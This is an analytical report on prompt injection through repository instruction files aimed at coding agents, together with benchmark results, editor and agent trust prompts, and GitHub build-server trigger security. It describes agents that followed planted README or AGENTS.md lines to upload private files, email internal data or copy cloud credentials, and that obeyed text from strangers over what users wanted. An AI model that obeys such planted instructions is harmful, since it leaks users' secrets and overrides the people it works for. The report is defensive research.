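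Direct commands in the README worked best, and the agent was more likely to skip a step presented as a suggestion. It seldom emailed the file when asked but readily uploaded or copied it, even though each action would give the file to a stranger. Kao and colleagues suspect that models have learned to be careful with email and haven't extended that caution to ordinary file operations.

They also moved the instruction out of the README and into linked pages. The agent uploaded the file in 6 of 7 trials when the instruction was in the README, in all 7 when it was one or two links away, and in 3 of 7 when it was four links away. Despite having only seven trials per position, Kao and colleagues recommend that agents follow no more than one level of links. That would still expose agents to instructions one link away, where the attack worked at least as well as in the README.

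The coding agent OpenDevin found the private file and issued the correct command to copy it to the attacker. The attack failed only because the agent's sandbox blocked outgoing traffic, so an attack's failure in a sandbox is weak evidence that the model recognised it. In a simulation with four other models, the model called a function that would have leaked data in between 46% and 79% of runs. The study did not include Cursor or Copilot.

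A user who asks an agent to follow the setup notes adopts them only for setting up the project. Most of what Kao and colleagues left in the READMEs was legitimate, so an agent that ignored the whole file would have been safe but no help with the setup. The agent had to recognise that one step had nothing to do with the installation, which it should be able to do fairly quickly by asking what a contractor would do.

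### Does the model rank a README below the user?

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tests whether models give the user's instructions priority over text that a tool returns. In each of 1,824 tests, the user gives the model a harmless task, and a tool's output contains a conflicting instruction. In the coding tests, that instruction is in a repository's README, which the model must call a tool to read. The model passes if it doesn't follow the instruction in the tool's output. McCauley and colleagues ran 32 model configurations five times each.

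On average, the models passed 69.6% of these tests, compared with 84.6% of tests in which the user tried to override the developer's system prompt. Scores differed much more between models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100.0%, GPT-5.4 97.2%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 90.6%, DeepSeek V3.1 33.7% and one large Qwen model 5.4%. These averages combine the coding tests with retail, health support and general tests, so they don't give a separate rate for coding agents.

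What the planted instruction asked for also mattered:

| What the planted instruction would change | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|
| Who gets to see information | 80.3% |
| Which actions the model takes | 77.7% |
| The target or details of an action | 76.7% |
| The accuracy or completeness of the answer | 66.7% |
| Whether the model does the user's task as asked | 66.6% |
| The language, wording or layout of the answer | 49.8% |

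Models were worst at resisting instructions that seem harmless. They passed only 46.2% of tests in which the tool output contained an instruction to add text to the answer, much like line B's "Powered by" credit, and 45.4% of tests in which the instruction was to misreport what the tool had returned. A false statement about a file the user hasn't read is harder to spot than an unwanted credit.

A warning in the system prompt helped on average. The models passed 63.4% of the tests without a warning, 69.3% with a brief instruction to distrust tool output, and 76.2% with a detailed one. But the gain varied by model, so a harness maker can't assume that a warning that works for one will work for another. Grok 4.20 rose from 31.0% to 88.9%, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, which started at almost the same level, reached only 35.2%.

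The 84% and 85% figures are not reliable rates for today's agents. They come from tests of Claude Sonnet 3.7 and mid-2025 editors, and Anthropic's later models resisted nearly all of the instructions that McCauley and colleagues planted. But the tests differ too much to show how far the older rates have fallen. McCauley and colleagues put every planted instruction in tool output, while the rules files in the Cursor tests reached the model as instructions. Codex gives a top-level AGENTS.md the user role, so a model that always ranks tool output correctly might still obey a hostile line in that file.

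### Do honest instruction files help?

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, gave Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code programming tasks with and without an instruction file. They used 300 tasks from popular projects that had no such file, and 138 from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written one. The agents worked on both sets without a file and with a model-generated one, and on the second set also with the developers' own file. Tests that the agents couldn't see determined whether a solution was correct.

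Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on the first set and 2 on the second, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones, which fits the earlier doubts about generated files.

The agents did follow the files. They used uv, a tool that installs Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which raised the cost of a task by roughly a fifth. With Claude Code, developers' files increased the average cost from $1.15 to $1.30. The harm *c* of obeying an honest file that the user never opened was therefore about 15 cents in this case, which supports the low figure used for line A.

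In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Codex redo 124 small pull requests from 10 projects, with and without the project's AGENTS.md. With the file, the median time fell by 28.6%, from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds, and the median amount of text the model produced fell by 16.6%. They didn't check whether the solutions were correct, but they read 50 of them to make sure that Codex had made a real attempt.

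Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested Claude Code on 15 tasks and Codex on 17, running each task three times with a context file and three times without. Claude Code succeeded in 53.3% of runs without the file and 55.6% with it, while Codex succeeded in 58.8% without it and 56.9% with it. Khatri estimates that a study this small would detect a 30-point improvement only 57% of the time, so the result rules out little on its own.

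| Study | Effect on correct solutions | Effect on time or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues | None significant | Cost up by about a fifth |
| Lulla and colleagues | Not measured | Median time down 28.6% |
| Khatri | None detectable | Mostly unchanged |

Khatri suggests that the earlier studies conflict because one tested Codex and the other Claude, and a task that is just hard enough to show an effect for one agent may be too easy or too hard for the other. The point about difficulty is plausible, and in Khatri's own results 6 of 15 tasks were borderline for only one of the two agents. But Gloaguen and colleagues also tested Codex, in two of their four combinations of agent and model.

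Lulla and colleagues didn't measure correctness, so the results conflict only on effort, and part of that conflict may come from what the files contain. An instruction to run every test makes an agent slower, for example, but a warning that the tests are slow makes it faster. One of Khatri's projects, a compiler called opshin, has a file warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With that file in its prompt, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per session instead of 3.7 and finished about 23% sooner. This result comes from only five tasks, and Khatri noticed the pattern after the fact. Lulla and colleagues also kept only projects whose files describe the code's structure and conventions, and they chose small changes, where time spent exploring the code makes up more of the total.

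However, Gloaguen and colleagues found that descriptions of a project's structure didn't help agents reach the relevant files sooner. Chance may also explain part of the difference, since the results for Codex with GPT-5.2 varied a lot from task to task. Running both sets of tasks with the same agent and sorting the files by the kind of instruction they contain could settle the matter.

None of these tests measures how well the agent's work fits the project. Hidden tests can't detect a badly formatted commit message or a broken naming rule, but a maintainer may reject a pull request for either. A file can therefore serve the user's purpose without raising the success rate. A file can also change individual results without changing the average. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026), 30 of 204 pairs of solutions differed in whether the code was secure, and the version written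 with the file was the secure one in 15 of those 30.

### A rule with no purpose

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested a rule unrelated to the task. A CLAUDE.md file told Claude Code to begin every new or changed function with a short marker comment, supposedly for an internal audit system. Without the rule, Claude Code wrote the marker in none of 1,669 functions, so any marker that appeared was due to the rule. The experiment covered 1,650 sessions, five tasks and two projects.

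McMillan varied the length of the file from 25 to 500 lines, the position of the rule, and the number of other instruction files. None of these had a detectable effect on how often Claude Code wrote the marker. For a simple rule, this experiment doesn't support Anthropic's advice to keep the file under 200 lines, though the advice may still be good for other reasons.

In some sessions, a second file contradicted the rule by forbidding comments inside functions. This made no detectable difference either, and the statistical evidence is stronger for no effect than for an effect the study missed. Claude Code apparently didn't treat the contradiction as a reason to drop the rule. It should have told the user about the conflict, but McMillan's measure can't show whether it did.

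Compliance declined over a session, with each additional function lowering the odds of a marker by about 5.6% on average. If Claude Code began at 90% and the decline were steady, its compliance would be about 84% ten functions later. But the decline was uneven and depended on the task, and McMillan looked for it only after seeing the data. The decline matters most for rules that an agent must never break, such as a ban on editing a folder, so a harness should enforce those itself.

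The marker is harmless but does nothing for the user's task. Claude Code wrote it because a file gave a plausible reason, and the "Powered by" header in the screenpipe pull request would have needed only a similar reason. These sessions show that an agent can reliably follow a rule without knowing whose interest it serves. They don't show that Claude Code would add a stranger's advertisement, since a company may well have an audit system and the user could have written the file.

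### What a success rate leaves out

An attack success rate depends on the attacks the researchers wrote. Liu and colleagues disguised their instructions only by removing openly hostile words and presenting the commands as debugging steps, so a determined attacker might do better. McCauley and colleagues planted instructions that also followed fixed patterns, and an attacker who knows a model resists those can try others. Even a low success rate is useful to an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, at least one of 200 will succeed about 63% of the time.

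The rate also depends on what the agent is allowed to do. With automatic approval and an open network connection, one bad decision by the model is enough to leak a file, but OpenDevin made the same decision and leaked nothing. A user can't apply the published rate to their own laptop without comparing permissions. None of these tests included a user who approves requests out of habit.

An attack success rate usually doesn't show whether the agent warned anyone. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) checks separately whether data left the test environment and whether the agent flagged the planted text, refused to act on it or warned the user. This distinguishes an agent that noticed the attack from one that was lucky, for example because it never reached the malicious file. A user who receives a warning can also tell the maintainers.

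Some repository text is neither an attack nor useful to the user. When Nakibly and Babo classified hidden text in READMEs, they recorded separately whether it looked malicious, self-serving, opposed to AI or merely operational. Tests of agents would benefit from the same distinction, because an agent might refuse every command to steal a password and still obey one to add a credit to all of the user's projects.

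An agent could also do very well in experiments with hostile text by ignoring all repository text, but it might then leave out the tests that the maintainers expect. McCauley and colleagues included ordinary tasks without planted instructions, on which models averaged 98.3%, but these don't show whether a model would follow a reasonable request in a README. In the studies of honest files, following the file is usually the desired behaviour. To find out whether an agent can tell honest instructions from hostile ones, researchers would have to put both in the same repository.

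### An experiment on authorship

Line F and the steps that reproduce the bug differ from line A partly in who wrote them, so the obvious experiment is to keep the words the same and change the author. *Harness-IF* (2026) comes close, with a library of 642 rules that it can move between the system prompt, a project file and the user's message without changing their meaning. But its main comparison of 12 models keeps each rule in whichever place suits it. Moving a rule also isn't enough to test the effect of its author, because a stranger and a maintainer can both write in the same issue thread.

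An experiment on authorship could give agents copies of real projects with a bug to fix. The researchers would put the same sentence in an AGENTS.md file through a maintainer's commit, in a stranger's comment on the issue, or in a dependency's documentation. To separate the effect of the author from that of the location, they would also need to test it in a maintainer's comment on the same issue and in an AGENTS.md line from an outsider's pull request. The sentences tested should include an ordinary test command, a harmless marker like McMillan's, a promotional credit, a request to upload the build log, and a plainly malicious command that can do no damage in a sandbox.

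Half of the runs should include a truthful label with each text, stating who wrote it and whether a maintainer approved it. The other half should give the agent what it gets now, which for Codex is a heading with a folder name. If authorship makes no difference without the label, the agent may have lacked that information. If it makes no difference with the label either, the model isn't using the information, and better records in the harness wouldn't help much.

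The researchers also need to know what users want. They could show developers the task, the sentence, who wrote it and where it appears, and ask whether they would want the agent to follow it. Each developer should see only one author for a given sentence, because people who see the same sentence with different authors will guess what the study is about. The share who approve is an estimate of *p* in the decision rule. The table uses invented shares and the costs assumed earlier for a test run, a log upload and a question to the user.

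| Line | Author | Users who would approve | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the full test suite | Maintainer | 95% | Follow and report |
| Run the full test suite | Stranger | 85% | Follow and report |
| Upload the build log | Maintainer | 60% | Ask |
| Upload the build log | Stranger | 5% | Don't follow |

An agent that treats a stranger and a maintainer alike handles the tests correctly but gets at least one of the uploads wrong. Each run's score would be the value the user lost compared with the best response, so a needless question would add a little to the score and a leaked log would add a lot. The scoring should also penalize an agent for following or rejecting an important line without mentioning it in its report.

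People's survey answers may differ from what they would want during real work. Many will probably answer that the agent should always ask, because its questions don't interrupt them in a survey. Some of the developers should therefore do the tasks with an agent that does interrupt them, and then judge what it did. These developers may approve of too much once they see that nothing went wrong, so the researchers should collect the survey answers first.

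The experiment would have to be fairly large. Detecting a 20-point difference between two authors takes about 98 runs for each if the rates are near 50%, and a 10-point difference takes about 392. Those figures assume independent runs, but repeated runs on the same bug aren't independent. Khatri found that extra repetitions added little and that detecting a 10-point difference in correctness would take roughly 120 to 200 different tasks. The test command and the build log would be sensible places to start, because the difference between what users want from a maintainer and from a stranger is likely to be easiest to see there.

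## How editors and coding agents ask users to trust a folder

The labels proposed for that experiment would show an agent who wrote each piece of text. Most current tools instead show a *trust prompt* when a user opens a folder, asking whether they trust its contents or its authors. The answer applies to the whole folder. The user in the running example will probably see this prompt before the agent reads any of the six lines.

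### A repository can't vouch for itself

Git makes a narrow check of this kind. It refuses to work in a repository if another user account owns the top folder. Git's developers added the check because one person on a shared computer could leave a repository where somebody else would run Git. On Windows, for example, every logged-in user can write to the top level of the C: drive by default. People who share a repository on purpose can add it to a list of exceptions called `safe.directory`. Git reads that list only from protected settings outside the repository. Git's documentation says this stops untrusted repositories from tampering with the list.

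The date library passes the check because the user's own account made the clone and owns every file in it. But the principle that a project may not declare itself safe applies to any tool that reads settings from a project, and coding agents have not always followed it.

### Workspace Trust in VS Code

Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor, runs project code when users may not expect it. For example, a small edit can start a *linter*, a program that checks code for mistakes, and the project may supply its own linter. Dias (2021) explains in *Workspace Trust* that Microsoft used to add a separate warning for each danger as people reported it, so users faced several slightly different questions about the same project. Dias calls this approach "a losing battle". In 2021 Microsoft introduced a single question, whether the user trusts the people who wrote the files in the folder.

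Someone who answers no can still read and edit the code in Restricted Mode. Microsoft's current documentation, *Workspace Trust*, lists AI agents, the terminal, debugging, tasks (commands the project defines for jobs such as building), some project settings, and extensions that don't support the mode as features it disables or limits. Microsoft includes agents because they could read a project file that contains a prompt injection. *Worktree trust* describes a similar mode in Zed, another editor, which doesn't apply a project's settings or tasks until the user trusts the folder.

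Microsoft has changed when VS Code asks users to trust a folder. In early tests, VS Code opened new folders in Restricted Mode and showed only small icons until some feature needed trust. People ignored the icons, thought they had broken something, and spent their time trying to fix it. Microsoft therefore released a version that asked immediately, in a dialog that blocked everything else. Users complained about the dialog, and Dias had turned it off for unfamiliar code. New folders now open in Restricted Mode again, with a banner across the top instead of a dialog.

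This suits people who clone a project only to read it, since they no longer have to answer anything. But agents don't run in Restricted Mode, so a user who wants an agent to fix the time-zone bug has to trust the folder first.

### What the coding agents ask

Coding agents have copied the trust prompt, but they differ in what they hold back until the user answers it. Besides ordinary settings, the relevant features are hooks and MCP servers. A *hook* is a command that the harness runs automatically at a set moment, such as the start of a session. An *MCP server* gives the agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol, and a project can define one that runs as a program on the user's machine.

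| Tool | What waits for a yes | Instruction file without a yes |
|---|---|---|
| VS Code | Agents, terminal, tasks, debugging, some settings and extensions | No agent runs, so none reads it |
| Claude Code | The interactive session and some of the project's settings | The session hasn't started |
| Codex | The project's `.codex` folder, including settings, hooks and command rules | Not on OpenAI's list of what Codex ignores |
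| Gemini CLI, with folder trust turned on | Project settings, MCP servers, custom commands | Not loaded |
| Pi | The project's extensions, skills, prompts and themes | Loaded anyway |

When someone starts an interactive session in a folder they haven't trusted, Claude Code asks whether they trust it and saves the answer for that folder. It skips this check in unattended runs. According to Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence*, some settings that a team commits take effect for each member only after that member trusts the folder, and a few never take effect from a repository.

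When a user tells Claude Code to stop asking about a command, it saves that permission in a local settings file and applies it without a trust step, but it still requires that step if the repository supplied the file. Anthropic could make the same distinction for CLAUDE.md, whose rules the prompt describes as the user's own instructions.

Codex ignores a project's `.codex` folder unless the user has trusted the project. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* also lists settings that Codex never accepts from a project, such as those that would redirect credentials, and Codex prints a warning if it finds one. AGENTS.md is outside the `.codex` folder. If Codex loads it even in untrusted projects, a user who declines to trust a project blocks its hooks, but the model still receives the text of AGENTS.md in the user role. Some set-ups make `.codex` read-only while Codex works, but that doesn't protect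 AGENTS.md, which NVIDIA's malicious library rewrote.

Gemini CLI has the most informative trust dialog. According to Google's *Trusted Folders*, it first scans the folder and lists the custom commands, MCP servers, hooks, skills and changed settings it finds. It also warns about dangerous settings, such as one that disables the sandbox. But folder trust is off by default, and the list has no category for GEMINI.md, although Barbaste and colleagues found that folder trust controls whether that file loads. If Gemini CLI is connected to an editor, the editor's trust setting takes priority. A user who trusted the folder in the editor to get a linter working may therefore have trusted it for the agent too.

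Pi, a minimal open-source agent, loads a project's instruction files even if the user declines to trust the folder. Its developers argue that nothing can protect against prompt injection through these files, and they describe project trust as "not a sandbox". They are open about this limitation, but a user who has just answered no will probably not expect the agent to still read the project's instructions.

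*TrustFall* (Utevsky, 2026) compared the trust dialogs of four command-line coding agents in May. Gemini CLI named each MCP server, and Cursor's agent warned about MCP servers without listing them. Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI asked only a general question about the folder. All four preselected yes and could start the project's servers as soon as the user accepted.

A tool could also scan the text, as Hermes does, but the scan would probably let line B through because a request for credit doesn't look like an attack. A false alarm would also keep the agent from seeing the test command in line A.

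### From opening the folder to the first request

A trust prompt can protect the user only if nothing from the project runs before they answer. Nizry's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* showed that in 2025 Claude Code ran several Git commands before showing its prompt. A malicious project folder could configure Git to start another program when those commands ran. Claude Code also applied some of the project's settings before the user answered. Anthropic first removed one of the Git commands, but Nizry then found a way to exploit another. Version 2.0.71 fixed the problems in December 2025. VS Code had a very similar flaw in 2021.

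Once users agree to trust a folder, they depend on having understood the question. Claude Code's older dialog warned that a project's MCP servers could execute code, and let the user trust the folder without enabling them. The version that Utevsky tested asked "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and did not mention servers. A cloned project could include a settings file that approved its own servers. Git's `safe.directory` rule prevents this kind of self-approval. Once the user agreed, those servers ran with all the user's permissions, including access to files outside the folder.

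Anthropic replied that users who answer yes consent to the project's full configuration, and that the boundary is working as designed when code runs afterwards. Utevsky accepts that Anthropic may draw the line there, but argues that the dialog doesn't tell users what they are agreeing to. This is a strong point, because Claude Code shows a separate red warning, with "No" preselected, when a project tries to turn off permission prompts. Anthropic answered that the two settings affect different parts of the product. Its current documentation describes a separate approval prompt for a project's MCP servers, but some sessions skip that prompt.

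Three months later, Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) described two ways for a trusted project to run code before the user types anything. In Codex, a project's settings could define an MCP server, which started as soon as the project opened. In Claude Code, a project's settings could change the list of folders the computer searches for programs. Claude Code runs Git automatically at the start of a session, so the project could make it run a program called "git" from the repository instead. That program could then call the real Git so that everything appeared normal.

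The model took no part in either demonstration, so permission prompts for the agent's commands didn't help, and neither would a model that resisted every prompt injection. Datadog's post doesn't report a reply from OpenAI or Anthropic, though Anthropic's answer to Utevsky seems to cover the Claude Code case. Datadog advises users to treat trusting a project like running its setup script, and to open unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment that contains no passwords. It also mentions a real campaign in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to clone and trust malicious projects, much like the job applicant's take-home exercise.

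Abutbul (2025), in *When Your Repo Starts Talking*, reported for the firm Prompt Security that VS Code's chat added AGENTS.md to every request by default, as instructions. In a demonstration, a developer asked Copilot a routine question in a project whose AGENTS.md looked like workflow notes. Copilot summarised internal data and emailed it to an outside address, describing its work as a security audit or health check.

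This was one demonstration with an email tool already available, so it doesn't show how often the attack would succeed. The post doesn't include a response from Microsoft or specify which approvals the developer had given. Microsoft's current Restricted Mode would keep the agent from running in a new clone until the user trusted the folder. After that, the trust prompt offers no protection, because the file is part of what the user has trusted.

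### One yes for three permissions

Accepting a trust prompt can allow the project's code to run, its settings to change how the tool behaves, and its instruction file to direct the agent. Users have different reasons for granting each permission. Someone who already uses the date library in their own work has good reason to run its tests, but that doesn't justify letting its authors choose which programs start with the agent, or adding a credit to the user's other projects.

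The usual wording, "Do you trust the authors?", obscures this difference because it is about whether the authors are likely to do harm. The user can truthfully answer yes about the date library, since Line B isn't harmful in that sense and its authors are honest people who want some publicity. But trusting them not to steal passwords doesn't mean agreeing to advertise for them.

Separating the permissions can help when the author is honest or the code runs in a sandbox. An honest author who would never hide an advertisement in a test suite may happily ask for one in AGENTS.md. And when the tests run in a sandbox, the agent can often do more than they can, as in NVIDIA's test. Separation adds little protection if the author is hostile and the code runs with the user's full permissions, because that code can already do more damage than a line in AGENTS.md. Dias makes a related point, that contributing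 to a project requires trusting its authors, since building and testing it runs their code. OpenAI's reply to NVIDIA was similar.

The user also answers the trust prompt before reading anything. Dias expects them to judge by the source, and trusts code from the user's own company more than code from a stranger. That is reasonable for deciding whether to run the code, but the user still doesn't know what AGENTS.md contains.

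A yes is also poor evidence of approval when the agent won't work unless the user says yes. Suppose 60% of users would approve of uploading the build log to the maintainers, as in the invented survey above, and 98% of those users accept the trust prompt. Suppose 95% of the others accept it too, because they all want the bug fixed. Among the users who accept, the share who would approve of the upload is 0.588/0.968, or about 61%, barely higher than the 60% among all users.

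Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code record which folders a user trusts, not what the folders contain, so they don't prompt again when an update adds a line, as Mindgard found for project settings. VS Code and Gemini CLI also let users trust a parent folder, which covers every project they put there later. Dias keeps trusted code in one parent folder and unfamiliar code in another. This is a good habit, but it only works if each clone goes in the right folder.

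Finally, people get used to saying yes to trust prompts. Utevsky claims, without giving data, that developers click through such prompts dozens of times a week, but Microsoft's tests showed that people readily ignore notices. Preselecting yes makes this worse because users can accept by pressing Enter.

### Consent tied to the exact text

A harness could ask for the three permissions separately and record exactly what the user approved. Codex already does this for hooks. It computes a *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the hook's definition, and skips the hook until the user has reviewed that version. A harness could do the same for AGENTS.md and show the user only the new lines when the file changes.

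The hash has to cover any files that a hook or instruction file refers to. Datadog points out that Codex hashes a hook's definition but not the scripts it starts, so somebody could change a script without triggering a new review. Instruction files have the same problem. Many projects in Zarzycki's census have a CLAUDE.md that only points to AGENTS.md. A hash of that CLAUDE.md wouldn't change when AGENTS.md did, so the harness would have to follow the pointer and hash AGENTS.md too.

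Asking about every change would also be a lot of work for the user. The median instruction set in the census takes three or four minutes to read, and the files had about 17.7 commits per project. A developer who works on ten such projects could therefore face up to 177 questions over the lifetime of the files. If each question carries the burden of 0.2 assumed earlier, the total is about 35, compared with a benefit of 1 from following a useful test command. There would be fewer questions in practice because one update often brings several commits, but a developer would still soon start approving changes without reading them, and a careful record of those approvals would be of little use.

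Microsoft's experience before 2021 is also a reason not to add more prompts. But the harness can separate permissions without asking about each one, by choosing a safe default for each and asking only when the user's task requires more.

- **Running code:** run the project's code in a sandbox without passwords, and ask before running it anywhere else.
- **Loading settings:** ignore the project's settings at first, list them as Gemini CLI does if the user wants them, and never accept the few that could redirect credentials or approve the project's own programs.
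- **Obeying text:** give the model AGENTS.md as information about the project, labelled with its origin, and ask only about lines that the user's request doesn't cover and that the user might want.

The last default works because the user's request is enough reason for the agent to follow most project conventions, even if nobody has adopted the file. The harness would need a hash only if the user went further, for example by telling the agent to follow this project's AGENTS.md from now on. After the next update, the harness would show the user any new lines and treat them as information until the user accepted them.

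These defaults will sometimes get in the way, for example when tests need the internet. That was part of the problem with the early Restricted Mode, where features stopped working and people blamed themselves. A coding agent can explain such failures better than a small icon can, because it already writes to the user. It can report that two tests failed because the sandbox has no network access, and ask whether to run them outside the sandbox.

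## How automated build systems handle code from forks

Build servers have long run strangers' code with nobody present to answer a trust prompt. In *continuous integration*, a server builds the project and runs its tests on each proposed change so that maintainers can see whether it breaks anything. Anyone can submit any code to a public project in a pull request, so the hosting site has to decide in advance what that code may do.

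### GitHub's two triggers

On GitHub, a workflow starts when a particular event, its *trigger*, occurs. Each run receives a *token*, a temporary key for acting on the repository. It may also receive *secrets*, the passwords and keys that maintainers store for jobs such as publishing a new version. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* compares the two main triggers for pull requests from forks:

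| | `pull_request` | `pull_request_target` |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow file that runs | The pull request's version | The project's own version |
| Code the server fetches by default | The pull request merged with the project | The project's existing code |
| Token | Read-only | Can make changes |
| Stored secrets | Withheld | Available |

With the `pull_request` trigger, an outsider can change the workflow file as well as the code. RunsOn, a vendor of build servers, points out that if these runs had access to secrets, anyone could open a pull request that prints them. GitHub therefore withholds the secrets and makes the token read-only. It also asks a maintainer to approve runs from first-time contributors, mainly to stop people from using the servers for their own purposes.

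These limits also block harmless jobs. With a read-only token, a workflow can't label a stranger's pull request or comment on it, so GitHub added the `pull_request_target` trigger. Workflows started this way use the workflow file and code from the project's *default branch*, the one people normally get when they clone. Nothing from the fork runs unless the maintainers arrange it, so GitHub can safely provide the secrets.

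### How the second trigger goes wrong

Suppose the date library's tests need a password for a private package registry. Under `pull_request`, tests on pull requests from forks fail because the server withholds the password. A maintainer switches to `pull_request_target`, which supplies the password but tests the project's existing code instead of the proposed change, so the maintainer adds a line to fetch the pull request's code. The test command runs a script in the repository, and that script now comes from the stranger.

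An attacker only has to open a pull request with a malicious script, and the server will run it with the project's secrets before anyone reviews it. Security researchers call this a "pwn request". GitHub says it has caused multiple *supply-chain* compromises, in which an attacker reaches a project's users through the project. Slashdot's *Python Devs Document 'De-fanging Dangerous Triggers In GitHub Actions'* (2026) reports that two security developers at the Python Software Foundation also say dangerous triggers have "repeatedly" caused real incidents. The attacker in the Amazon Q case got their token in a similar way.

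The mistake is easy to make because the maintainer has a good reason for each step. They need the password to run the tests, and the stranger's code is what they want to test.

### What GitHub has changed

GitHub long relied mostly on warnings, but it has recently begun to block the dangerous combination. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) announced that workflows triggered by `pull_request_target` now always come from the default branch. Previously, a pull request aimed at an old branch ran that branch's workflow file, including flaws that the maintainers had already fixed on the default branch.

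On 18 June 2026, GitHub (2026) released a version of its standard step for fetching code that refuses, by default, to fetch a fork's pull request into a privileged run. GitHub planned to extend this protection to older supported versions on 16 July. Maintainers can turn it off with a setting that GitHub named `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout` so that reviewers would notice it. The protection doesn't stop a workflow from fetching the same code with an ordinary Git command, and it doesn't cover workflows that start when someone comments on an issue.

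GitHub also previewed rules on who and what may start a workflow. An organisation can use these to let someone contribute code without letting them run the build (GitHub, 2026). Under a further rule from June, when a workflow opens a pull request with its own token, the tests do not run until someone with write access approves them (RunsOn). This would include pull requests that an agent on a build server opens with that token.

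The largest change is that, from 2 December, public repositories can't use the `pull_request_target` trigger unless a policy explicitly allows it (GitHub, *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2*, 2026). Private repositories are exempt. GitHub had planned to start on 2 November, but postponed the change and scheduled two trial blocks of two hours each.

GitHub also holds Actions runs it considers suspicious in public repositories. IlSoftware.it's *GitHub blocca Actions sospette con nuovo sistema di approvazione manuale* reports that someone with write access must approve these runs and that GitHub hasn't published its criteria for holding them. So maintainers can't tell which attacks the hold would miss. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* notes that the hold is separate from the change to fetching code.

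### Who sets the terms of a test

The principle behind these rules is that the author of a proposed change can have it tested but can't decide what permissions the test run gets. Under `pull_request`, the author can edit the workflow but can't give the run a more powerful token or more secrets. The author can even delete a failing test, so a passing result is only as good as the tests in the pull request, though maintainers can see such edits in the diff.

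When an agent reviews a pull request, the project's instruction file affects what the agent looks for. The obvious way to keep the pull request's author from controlling that file is to load it from the base branch.

Anthropic's ready-made workflow for Claude Code adopted part of this remedy after a security flaw. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-47751*, versions before 1.0.74 fetched the pull request's branch and started whatever MCP servers its configuration file defined. Once a privileged user or an automatic trigger started Claude on an outsider's pull request, the outsider's code could run on the build server and steal the workflow's secrets. The fixed version restores the `.claude` folder and the MCP file from the base branch. Rapid7's description doesn't mention CLAUDE.md, so it doesn't show whether a pull request's own CLAUDE.md can still instruct the reviewer.

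By contrast, in July 2026 GitHub switched Copilot code review from reading its instructions from the base branch to reading them from the head branch, which contains the proposed changes (GitHub, 2026). The change applies to AGENTS.md, skills and several other instruction files. GitHub says it made the change so that teams can try out new instructions before merging them, which is useful when the author is a member of the team.

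GitHub's current documentation describes no exception for forks. If there is none, an outsider could add a line to AGENTS.md saying that a folder contains generated code and needs no review, then put a flaw in that folder. Copilot's default firewall protects against data theft but not against a lenient review. Copilot's reviews don't count as approvals unless a project configures them to, which is a better protection. A project that does so should at least require a person to review any change to an instruction file.

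GitHub could keep the benefit for teams by reading the head branch when the author has write access to the project and the base branch otherwise. Its new step for fetching code already makes a similar distinction, since it doesn't restrict pull requests from within the same repository.

### Filtering by the author's standing

Build servers can also limit who may start an agent. According to Anthropic's *Security* (2025), only people with write access to the repository can start the company's workflow by default, and other bots can't. Anthropic warns that a setting that lifts this limit is a significant security risk. Similarly, *Claude Code Review*, a workflow used by the router operating system OpenWrt, responds to a command in a comment only if an owner, member or collaborator wrote the comment.

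The person who starts the agent usually didn't write everything it reads. A maintainer may ask Claude to look at a thread full of strangers' comments. Jha's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* describes a flaw that let someone who wasn't allowed to start Claude add text to a run after a maintainer had authorised it.

GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which run coding agents on its build servers, also filter what the agent reads. According to GitHub, a component between the agent and GitHub checks each issue, pull request or comment the agent requests and removes any that rank too low before the model receives them. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* gives the ranking, and the table's last column applies it to the date library.

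| Level | What belongs there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests and commits on the default branch | AGENTS.md, with lines A and B |
| Approved | Text from owners, members and collaborators | A maintainer's comment on the bug |
| Unapproved | Text from contributors, including first-time ones | A comment from someone who once fixed a typo |
| None | Text from users with no history in the project | Line F, if its author is new |
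| Blocked | Text from users the project has blocked | A known spammer's comment |

According to a GitHub configuration reference, the default minimum level in public repositories is "approved". The agent would then not receive line F, but it also wouldn't receive the comment with the steps to reproduce the bug, because another stranger wrote it. Maintainers can raise particular users to the approved level or lower the minimum. A maintainer could also repeat the steps in their own comment, which would count as approved and show that somebody had checked them.

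The ranking measures a person's standing in the project, which is what a maintainer's own agent needs. It is less useful to someone who has cloned the project, because it gives line B the highest rank.

### Codex without anyone watching

Codex can run interactively or in an unattended mode intended for build servers and scripts. Waizman (2026), in *OpenAI Codex injection in AGENTS.md*, reported for the firm Backslash Security that Codex asked the user to approve each command in interactive sessions but not in unattended runs.

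Waizman added a line to a project's AGENTS.md that listed copying the user's cloud credentials to a temporary folder as a required step before every task. He ran Codex unattended and asked it only to say hello. Codex copied the credentials, calling this a "project-required pre-task command", and then said hello. The sandbox limited where Codex could write but didn't prevent it from reading credentials elsewhere on the machine.

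The credentials never left the machine in this demonstration, although the post's title mentions exfiltration. Network access was off by default in that mode, so an attacker would have needed a run with network access or some other way to collect the copied credentials. The post includes a log only for the unattended run. OpenAI has since blocked this command, and Codex now stops when an instruction asks for a known credentials file. Waizman objects that a disguised command or a series of small steps might still work, and that the difference between the modes remains.

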